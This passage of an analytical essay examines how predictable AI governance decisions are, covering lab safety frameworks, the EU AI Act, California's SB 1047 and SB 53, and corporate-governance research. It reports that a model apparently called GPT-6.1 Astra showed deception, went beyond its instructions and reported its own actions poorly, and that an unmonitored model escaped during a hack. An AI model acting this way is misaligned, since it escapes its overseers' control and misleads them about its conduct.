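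Four weeks later, a prediction based on the same habits would have been wrong. OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with two sister models in September, and it planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28 the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had scrapped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorized scope and reporting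 its own actions.

Someone who knew of the October plan would sensibly have given the launch about a 95% chance, and would have scored 0.90. That score doesn't make the forecast a bad one, since events forecast at 95% should fail to happen one time in twenty. The published rules gave little reason for a lower forecast. The 2025 framework sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It treats deception mainly as something that safeguards must deal with once a model is dangerous in one of those areas. It has no rule that a new model must be at least as honest as the old one, so outsiders could not have looked up the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

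However, the safety overview of September 3 mentioned a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test of conduct that the model must pass before staff may use it. A careful reader could have concluded that such tests could now stop a model, and lowered their forecast from 95% to perhaps 90%.

The shelving is the best public evidence that OpenAI's safety staff have real authority, because a decision made on safety grounds held against a commercial plan. But it cost the company less than shelving GPT-6 Astra would have, because customers already had Astra. It also came after a summer of hacks and subpoenas, when a model that exceeded its instructions could have done the company unusual damage. The same test scores might not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

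### Rewriting the rules

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, set up the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group and limited releases by level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI could release only models rated "medium" or lower in every category after safeguards. The company had already rated GPT-4o, among other models, "medium" for persuasion, where a rating one level higher after safeguards would have barred release.

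In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said persuasion didn't fit the new definition of severe harm and that it would rely on other policies, such as its ban on using the models for political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quoted the old worst-case threshold, content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone" to act against their own interest, and argued that society's defenses against persuasion didn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. Nothing public shows that a "high" rating was close. If it was, OpenAI removed the rule before it could apply, which critics would have found harder to detect than a breach.

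The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A forecaster therefore has to watch other labs' releases as well as OpenAI's text, but would learn from the announcement when the company uses the clause.

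OpenAI's 2026 rewrite looks different. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. Although OpenAI had begun the rewrite before it rated Astra, it used the old definition for the rating, so it didn't rewrite the rule to get the model released. The changes it had already made also went beyond the old text. It made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools on its most capable models, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. After a public failure, a company may rewrite its rules to make them stricter.

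An outsider could have predicted that OpenAI would rewrite the text, since it had announced this in 2025 and promised to review the text every year, but predicting the new content from the old text would have been mostly guesswork.

Anthropic has changed its rules more often. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, patterned on laboratory biosafety levels, and requires stricter safeguards at each higher level.

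| Version | What it added | What it dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels, and a promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Formal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Time allowed between tests rose from three months to six |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New thresholds for state weapons programs and for automated AI research | By now, no promise to define the next safety level's tests before reaching the current one |
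| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security at level 3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports and a safety roadmap | The promise to pause whatever competitors did |

The May 2025 change is the clearest case of a lab loosening a rule when it was about to apply. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3. The old wording would have required protection against some of its own employees with access to the model's weights, which is very hard to achieve. Most of the rule still applied. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 needed level 3, but it couldn't rule this out, so it put the stricter safeguards in place.

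The February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and its own commitments no longer include stopping training alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME at the time that pausing while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. That is a serious argument, but people could have made it just as well in 2023, when keeping the promise seemed easy because no model was near the levels that would trigger it. A skeptical forecaster could have predicted then that Anthropic would drop the promise the first time it was really tested, though the timing was much harder to foresee.

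Changing the safety policy takes more people at Anthropic than at OpenAI. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews a proposed change and leadership decides. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Yet OpenAI's framework went unchanged from April 2025 until at least August 2026, while Anthropic changed its policy five times between February and July 2026. Tsebelis argued that extra approvals slow change only if the people giving them disagree, and Anthropic's board evidently disagreed little.

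OpenAI's newer legal document is probably harder to change quietly. The company's legal department oversees updates, and the Safety and Security Committee sees the material ones. OpenAI must publish material updates, with its reasons, within 30 days, so forecasters learn of them, though only afterward.

In most of these cases, when a written rule conflicts with a launch date, the lab meets most of the rule, rewords the part it can't meet, and launches close to the date. This pattern is a rough guide for forecasting. The exception so far is GPT-6.1 Astra, where the obstacle was the model's behavior in testing, which the company couldn't fix by rewording the rule.

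### A delay that no rule required

This rule of thumb would not have predicted a delay that Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

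In February, Anthropic dropped its written promise to pause, but it paused anyway nine months later. While the promise stood, outsiders could predict a pause by asking whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were ready. After February, they had to guess what Amodei and a few colleagues thought about the risk and about competitors. Predicting the company's choices became more like forecasting a single executive than a routine, even though it still had a long written policy.

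Few outsiders would have put the chance of such an announcement by the end of 2026 above 5%, for a score of 0.90. Anthropic had listed its shares that same month, and newly listed companies don't like to announce delays. But there were some signs the other way. OpenAI had held back its own largest run in August, 394 of its employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and the "Part 2" in Amodei's title means he had already made a public case for slowing down. Someone who gave these signs proper weight might have reached 15%, which scores 0.72, and would still have been mostly surprised.

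How much the delay tells us about written rules depends on whether the old policy would have required it. It might not have, because the old promise applied only once safeguards had fallen short of a set standard, and Amodei cited no such failure. In that case, the chief executive went beyond anything the rules had ever required. But because the delay is voluntary, Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. Outsiders cannot hold the company to January or to the six weeks, whereas critics could at least quote the 2023 promise back at it.

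As an experiment, Anthropic has also adopted a written rule to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Outsiders can't see when this internal use starts, so they will have to trust the company's account of whether it waited.

### Who notices when a lab departs from its rules

Outsiders can compare a lab's conduct with its published rules only if they learn about that conduct. At OpenAI, they have usually learned about it late, and often from someone with a grievance.

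The oldest example became public in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati left the company in 2024, so the episode predates the 2025 framework and took at least a year and a half to become public.

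If her account is right, the review rule worked in one respect, because a senior insider knew that skipping the review needed an excuse and could tell that the excuse was false. No outsider could have forecast the episode. The steps in a framework describe what is supposed to happen, so a forecaster should allow a few percent for the chance that someone uses an excuse to avoid one.

The next departure came to light on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Not For Private Gain's review of the restructuring traces the hack to trouble that began two months before the disclosure, while models were still in training. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring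 on the work it considered riskiest, and the framework left that choice to the company. Someone checking OpenAI's conduct against the framework would have found nothing wrong until the hack.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the hack, and had given the work to senior staff in other teams to streamline the company before a share listing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and a day later added OpenAI's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its story. Neither side disputed that senior people inside existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so they disagreed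 partly about what counts as a team.

In June, it would have been hard to forecast whether OpenAI's Preparedness team would exist in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the company had advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, and OpenAI's legal framework still listed that job in 2026. Given this evidence, a forecaster might well have said 90%. Their Brier score would have been 0.01 if the judge believed OpenAI and 0.81 if the judge believed the newspaper. The written rules didn't settle which was right, because the 2025 framework gives its duties to the advisory group, the company's leadership and the board committee, and doesn't require a separate Preparedness team.

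In the fall OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and a week later they wrote to the company's safety committees. Their letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) gives only one side of the dispute. OpenAI's case appears only through the accusations that the three deny, and some of those may have been rumors rather than the company's stated reasons.

| Employee | Accusation the letter answers | The employee's account |
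|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Sharing too much with outside groups | Was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, in the Hugging Face investigation, and followed the policies as they then stood |
| Mikita Balesni | Sharing too much with outside groups | Worked with other labs on keeping models' reasoning readable, with the knowledge of board members and top executives |
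| Jasmine Wang | Reading an executive's email | Had authorized access that the IT staff failed to remove, opened one sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes |

All three also denied leaking a story about new model designs to The Information, a technology news site. An outsider can't judge who is right. The letter does show that the employees themselves weren't sure of the rules. Korbak and colleagues wrote that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time", and that coworkers no longer knew what was allowed. If people inside couldn't predict which conduct would get them fired, outside forecasters couldn't either. The dismissals may also make later departures harder to see, since reporters, outside evaluators and committees of part-time directors all depend on staff who are willing to talk.

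Paul Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee 19 days before GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A member with this view is presumably more willing than most to ask for a delay. But Jain attributed the cancellation to test results, and the timing alone doesn't show that the committee played a part in it.

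Outsiders can't find out much more, because the committee doesn't publish its votes or questions. According to the Chinese report on the appointment, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, hadn't commented publicly on the summer's incidents. Christiano wrote that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which for now are mostly its launches and accidents.

Outside auditors could shorten the wait. On September 12 Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and the dismissed researchers urged OpenAI not to use their case as an excuse to back out. If OpenAI broke this promise, METR's staff would know at once because they wouldn't have the access, whereas outsiders couldn't detect a breach of most of the framework that quickly. A forecaster can put a probability on OpenAI keeping the promise and check the answer within months,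 unless a contract stops the auditors from speaking.

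## Laws that need many agreements: the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

A lab's leaders can rewrite their own safety rules, but a law changes only when several bodies that answer to different voters agree on one text. According to veto-player theory, such laws should change rarely and mostly in small steps. Forecasters of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047 still had to predict whether each would pass, what it would contain and when it would apply, and these questions were not equally easy to answer.

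### Who had to agree in Brussels

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the 27 national governments vote, must then adopt the same text. Negotiators from all three usually agree on the text in closed meetings called trilogues.

In the Council, a law needs the votes of 15 governments that represent 65% of the EU's population. *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs* (Tsebelis, 2005) found that when the EU had 25 members, 3.6% of the possible combinations of governments could pass a law under the old voting rule and 10% could under the new one, which is close to today's. The new rule also requires at least four governments to block a law, so France, Germany and Italy can't do it by themselves, even though they have about 47% of the EU's population and a veto needs only 35%.

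Those three governments led the fight over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many different tasks. Negotiators often called them foundation models. Positions on them moved a good deal:

| Who and when | Position on general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No separate rules |
| Council, December 2022 | Some requirements, with the details left to later Commission acts |
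| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding rules in the law itself, in layers |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | A code of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| Commission, November 2023 | Tiers of rules, but weaker ones |

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council settled its position. A forecaster in 2021 could have predicted the law's main structure, with bans for the worst uses and strict rules for high-risk ones, and still missed the chapter that became the most contested.

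### The objection of November 2023

Negotiators were making progress in late October (Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*). Then France and Germany turned against the tiered approach to foundation models that Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, had been working out. On Friday, November 10, Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early over this opposition. Eight days later France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology, and wanted penalties only after repeated breaches of a code of conduct (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*).

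IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports two forecasts by Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament. He would have given the law a 0% to 10% chance when negotiators left the room that Friday. By Wednesday he put the chance of finishing before the June 2024 European elections at 50%. The law passed in time, so the first forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.81 and the second 0.25, where lower is better.

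An outsider who knew less about the mood of the negotiations might have done better. The three governments didn't have the votes to block the law alone, and they wanted to change only one chapter of it. Both sides also wanted to finish before the elections. A forecast of 75% would have been reasonable and would have scored 0.06.

### What the lobbying changed

Influencing the law's content was much easier than influencing whether it passed. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, described how two startups had reached the French and German governments. The main lobbyist for Mistral, a French company with 22 employees, was Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, met with ministers and senior officials 12 times between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha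 asked for the law to regulate applications but not models, which is very close to what the joint paper proposed.

The group has an interest in finding that lobbying works, and a government that hopes for a national AI champion may not need much persuading. But France and Germany had backed the Council's position in December 2022, which *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) says the governments adopted unanimously, and O had called for more regulation while he was a minister. The startups' arguments are at least a likely cause of the change. The lobbyists also had to win over only two of the 27 governments, and they had good access to both, because those two could put at risk a deal that everyone else wanted.

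The change in the final text was smaller. The last talks opened on the afternoon of December 6, and negotiators settled the chapter on models within the first 22 hours. Developers of all general-purpose models must publish summaries of their training data and keep technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted remained as a way for companies to show that they comply with the binding rules.

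Agence Europe judged that Parliament seemed to have prevailed on models, and the governments on police and security uses of AI. This fits a trade of concessions. Suppose the rules on models are worth 5 to Parliament and −2 to the governments, while wide exceptions for the police are worth 5 to the governments and −3 to Parliament. Neither would pass alone, because one side would lose from it, but together they leave Parliament 2 better off and the governments 3 better off. Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said in November that the disputes were linked and needed solving in parallel. A forecaster who studied only the chapter on models would have missed this link.

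Corporate Europe Observatory called the result a major victory for the companies, because most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed for models were gone and only GPT-4 then met the higher threshold. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the law "perfectly manageable." The two judgments rest on different comparisons. The companies gained a lot compared with Parliament's June text, but they lost on the main point of the November joint paper, because the rules are binding and carry fines.

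France and Germany reportedly kept pushing for changes after the deal, which the law firm Pinsent Masons noted was unusual because that stage is normally routine. The governments still approved the text unanimously in February 2024, and Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46. By then it was easy to defend a 95% forecast that the Act would become law.

### Dates written into law

The AI Act took effect in stages, and in 2024 its timetable looked like the easiest part to forecast, since anyone could read it in the final article. Two years later, Parliament and the Council changed it:

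| Rules | Date in the 2024 law | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| New ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

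The rules for high-risk systems depended on technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. Someone who in August 2024 gave a 95% chance that the high-risk rules would apply on time would have had a Brier score of 0.90, where lower is better. Lowering the forecast to 30% after the second missed deadline would have brought the score to 0.09. Few people outside the industry follow standards committees, but their deadlines were public, and tracking them would have predicted the date better than relying on the law.

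The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. The many veto players made little difference this time, because doing nothing meant a large change. The three parties in the earlier example want strictness of 2, 5 and 8, and cannot agree on any change while the rules are at 3. If the law will move the rules to 12 on a set date unless they act, all three will accept anything between 4 and 12. Such a deadline makes an agreement very likely, but its content is still hard to predict.

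The talks still broke down once, on April 28, 2026, after twelve hours of negotiation. According to Conventus Law, negotiators did not dispute the postponement but disagreed over AI systems inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. Parliament wanted to move many of these out of the AI Act's direct reach, and the Council was reluctant (IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*). Nine days later they reached a deal that moved machinery out and set up a procedure for settling overlaps in other sectors. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, nine days before the old deadline.

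In both 2023 and 2026, negotiators reached an agreement within a month of a walkout or a failed session. These are only two cases, but they suggest that forecasters shouldn't lower the odds of a deal by much when a trilogue collapses ahead of a hard deadline.

The new dates may not hold either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considered the AI Act too demanding on high-risk systems and the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to gain time. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still writing the rest. With a little over a year to go, the chance of another postponement seems to be about 35%.

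The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, and the Commission makes many of the decisions about these rules alone. Tsebelis expected officials to gain power when lawmakers are deadlocked, because the lawmakers can't easily overrule how officials interpret a law. The Commission points developers of general-purpose models to a code of practice and hasn't asked for standards on them. It also chooses whom to investigate. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions about their safety incidents. Parliament's votes are little help in predicting whether the Commission will go on to fine anyone.

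### SB 1047 reaches the governor

An ordinary California bill has three veto players: the two houses of the legislature and the governor. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon.

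The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Over the summer, companies, investors and scientists argued over it in hearings and open letters. Anthropic proposed amendments in July, and in August an Assembly committee adopted several of them. The committee removed a planned new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements, changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Meta and Google remained opposed, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House.

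The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Because the legislative session had ended, Newsom couldn't send the bill back for changes and could only sign or veto it. After months of public argument, the outcome depended on him alone. Like the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the legislature needed to know what the other side would accept, but Newsom had said little about the bill. The committees had bargained with companies, which had said much more, although his consent mattered most.

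The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, enough for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. California's lawmakers hadn't overridden a veto in more than four decades.

In 2024 Newsom vetoed about 16% of the bills that reached him, so a forecaster relying on that rate would have given SB 1047 an 84% chance of being signed and received a Brier score of 0.71. But Newsom had warned in May against overregulating AI, and on September 17, at a software company's conference in San Francisco, he expressed concern that the bill could have a chilling effect on the industry. A forecaster who then lowered the estimate to 40% would have scored 0.16.

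In the legislature, outsiders changed the bill's wording in public, and observers can trace which amendment came from whom. It is unknown how much the companies, Pelosi or the bill's famous supporters influenced Newsom's decision, and he might have made the same one without them.

### From the veto to SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In its final report, in June 2025, the group favored transparency, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow much of that advice, and Newsom signed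 it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty to take reasonable care | Required and public |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Required | Not required |
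| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation that causes harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 would have been a poor predictor of what he later signed, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. The burden on companies was a better predictor, since SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety framework that several of them already had. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it.

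By September 2025 a forecaster could confidently predict that Newsom would sign. His own advisers had recommended much of the content, and a few days earlier he had spoken well of a bill on his desk. When a veto player rejects a bill and then appoints experts, the appointment also gives the proposers a rough idea of what to offer next time. People who wanted a California law on frontier AI ultimately achieved more by influencing the experts' report than they had by winning votes in the legislature.

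### Congress says no and the president goes ahead

SB 53 came close to being unenforceable before it passed. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives approved, by one vote, a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The moratorium's supporters used a budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, instead of the 60 votes most other bills need, which in effect removed a veto player.

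On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin makes the outcome look more certain than it was. Two days earlier Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, but she abandoned the deal the next day. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. A forecaster who had put its chances at 40% that weekend wouldn't have been foolish.

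Supporters tried again in the fall with the annual defense bill and failed. On December 11, 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and he called for a proposal for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

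An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order was a weaker tool than the moratorium. SB 53 still took effect on January 1, 2026, and OpenAI published a framework to comply with it. But the order needed only the president's signature, while the moratorium also had to pass both chambers of Congress. Reversing the order takes either a later president's signature or a law. Trump could veto that law, and 34 senators would be enough to sustain the veto. Many of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium would presumably not vote to override a president of their own party.

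Deadlock in Congress moved the question to the president, who could act without its agreement, so a forecaster who treated the 99 to 1 vote as final would have been wrong. Three weeks after the vote, the White House published an AI plan that proposed keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. The press obtained a draft of the order in November, and Trump announced it on social media three days before signing it. The order was therefore plausible as early as July and easy to predict by December.

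Outsiders also had different people to influence. In June, governors, child-safety groups and state lawmakers of both parties could reach many senators, but in December the people who mattered were a few White House advisers, as with chip exports.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centers, according to the voter surveys Uuk cites. From January the president and Congress will disagree more, so a federal law overriding the states looks less likely and more executive orders look likely. The EU expects a weakened president to be easier to bring into a global agreement on AI.

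### Agencies that share a job

A veto player can at least block a decision, but when several agencies share a job, it may be unclear who can make a lasting one. The planned US-China dialogue on AI safety, agreed when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, has this problem on both sides. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington made no matching announcement at the time.

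Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows most about testing advanced models, but it can't license or block them, and its agreements with the labs are voluntary. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the trade talks that produced the dialogue and has the president's confidence, but he has only a small staff. The national cyber director and the National Security Agency also want a leading role. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks under top-secret conditions since 2024.

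In China, the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission, the security services and the army all have a role in AI policy. The foreign ministry represents China in talks abroad but can't direct any of these bodies. CnAISDA, which seems to be the closest counterpart to CAISI, is a network of institutes, and the network itself doesn't test models.

Asia Society says a government needs five things for a lasting agreement: technical testing, security authority, a grasp of industrial policy, diplomacy and access to the top leader. If each had an independent 0.8 probability of being in place, a government would have all five 33% of the time, and two governments would have all ten 11% of the time. In practice the five are surely correlated, since a president who cared enough could order several agencies to cooperate at once. Still, the arithmetic shows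 why agreement between two leaders is a weak guide to what their officials will produce.

The one precedent is a channel between American and Chinese officials, who held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society blames its staffing, since diplomats and White House officials ran it without technical experts who had authority over AI models. The change of president could explain the lapse about as well, because the new administration dropped much of what the old one had started.

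The two governments will probably meet, since two leaders can arrange that, but a binding agreement within a year probably has a few percent chance at most. The chance of a smaller step, such as an exchange on how to test whether models can help people make nuclear or biological weapons, depends on who attends. Asia Society is watching whether China sends Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. If CAISI's testers also come, with Bessent's backing, the odds of a technical exchange should rise. If only diplomats come, Geneva is probably the best guide to the outcome.

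## What large samples show: companies, central banks, courts and AI forecasts

The US-China channel that lapsed after Geneva is a single precedent, so a forecaster can't learn much from it. Famous AI cases such as Altman's dismissal and the export order against Anthropic also mislead, since people study them because almost nobody expected them. Someone who knows AI decisions mainly through such cases will think AI decisions are harder to predict than they are.

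Suppose a lab makes 100 decisions, and each time a forecaster gives a 95% chance that it will do what everyone expects. If those probabilities are right, about five decisions will be surprises, and journalists will mostly write about those five. The forecaster's average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.05 over all 100 decisions but 0.90 over the five surprises.

Selective news coverage can also distort a comparison between an executive and a committee. Suppose 5% of each one's decisions surprise the public, and reporters cover 5% of each one's ordinary decisions. Suppose they also cover 80% of the executive's surprises, because a powerful person's change of mind makes a good story, but only 20% of the committee's. Surprises then make up 46% of the executive's decisions in the news and 17% of the committee's, although the two are equally predictable.

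Counting every decision of a given kind, including the dull ones, avoids this problem. Researchers have nearly done this for large companies, central banks and the US Supreme Court.

### Companies with powerful chief executives

Sah and Stiglitz argued that a group's members cancel out each other's quirks. If so, companies should have steadier results when several people share the decisions. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) tested this with 1992–1999 data on 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, excluding financial firms and utilities.

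They couldn't observe a chief executive's power directly, so they looked for three signs of it. For each company, they estimated how much its stock usually moved with the market, then calculated the part of each month's return that the market didn't explain. This part averaged 6.5% in size, whether it was a gain or a loss. They then checked whether it was larger under powerful chief executives, after adjusting for the company's size, age, debt, industry and range of businesses, and for the chief executive's shareholding and time in the job.

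| Sign of power | Share of company-years | Effect on the unexplained monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive founded the company | 9% | 18.5% larger |
| No other executive sits on the board | 29% | 4.6% larger |
| The chief executive is chair and also president, or is chair and the company has no president or chief operating officer | 41% | No clear difference |

In a separate test of how much each company's returns varied over the eight years, volatility was about 22% higher under founders. Powerful chief executives ran both the best and the worst performers. Average returns were twice as spread out among the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives as among the fifth with the least powerful.

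The effect depended on how much freedom managers have in an industry, which Adams and colleagues measured using academics' ratings. In constrained industries, such as petroleum refining, a powerful chief executive made virtually no difference to stock returns. The effect came from industries where managers have more choice. The ratings did not cover AI developers, but their leaders choose what to build and how much to spend with few outside limits, so they probably belong with the less constrained industries. Founders also run several of the main labs.

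Chief executives had a hand in choosing directors in 40% of company-years, and their involvement made no difference to volatility. Adams and colleagues suggested that power over other executives may matter more than power over outside directors, who depend on the chief executive for information anyway. The result is relevant to companies like Meta, where the chief executive in effect picks the board.

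Boards themselves may still matter. *Board size and the variability of corporate performance* (Cheng, 2008) found that companies with larger boards had steadier stock returns and profits, spent less on research, and made fewer acquisitions and restructurings. This fits Tsebelis's claim that big changes are safer to rule out when many people must agree.

### Do powerful leaders cause the volatility?

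Causation could also run the other way. A company in trouble may give its chief executive more power so that it can act faster, and one that has just done very well may let its chief executive take more. Board size and steady results could also both reflect a company's complexity. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, found that complex companies, which need more advice, have larger boards with more outside directors. If complex companies also tend to have steadier results, part of Cheng's pattern would appear even if directors had no effect on those results.

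Adams and colleagues tested whether changes to the board came before extreme returns or after them. Extreme returns became more likely in the two periods after a chief executive became the only executive on the board. Extreme returns didn't make that board change more likely, and if anything made it less likely. The test provides little evidence about founders, who had the largest effect, because founder status changed in only 1% of company-years.

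For founders they used a different method, comparing companies whose founders had died before 1992 with the rest, and companies that had one founder with those that had several. Founders who have died cannot be chief executive, and their deaths presumably have little other effect on returns decades later. The estimated effect was about four times as large as before, which would mean that having a founder as chief executive nearly doubles a company's volatility, and that is hard to believe. Companies with living founders probably differ from the others in ways the adjustments missed, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

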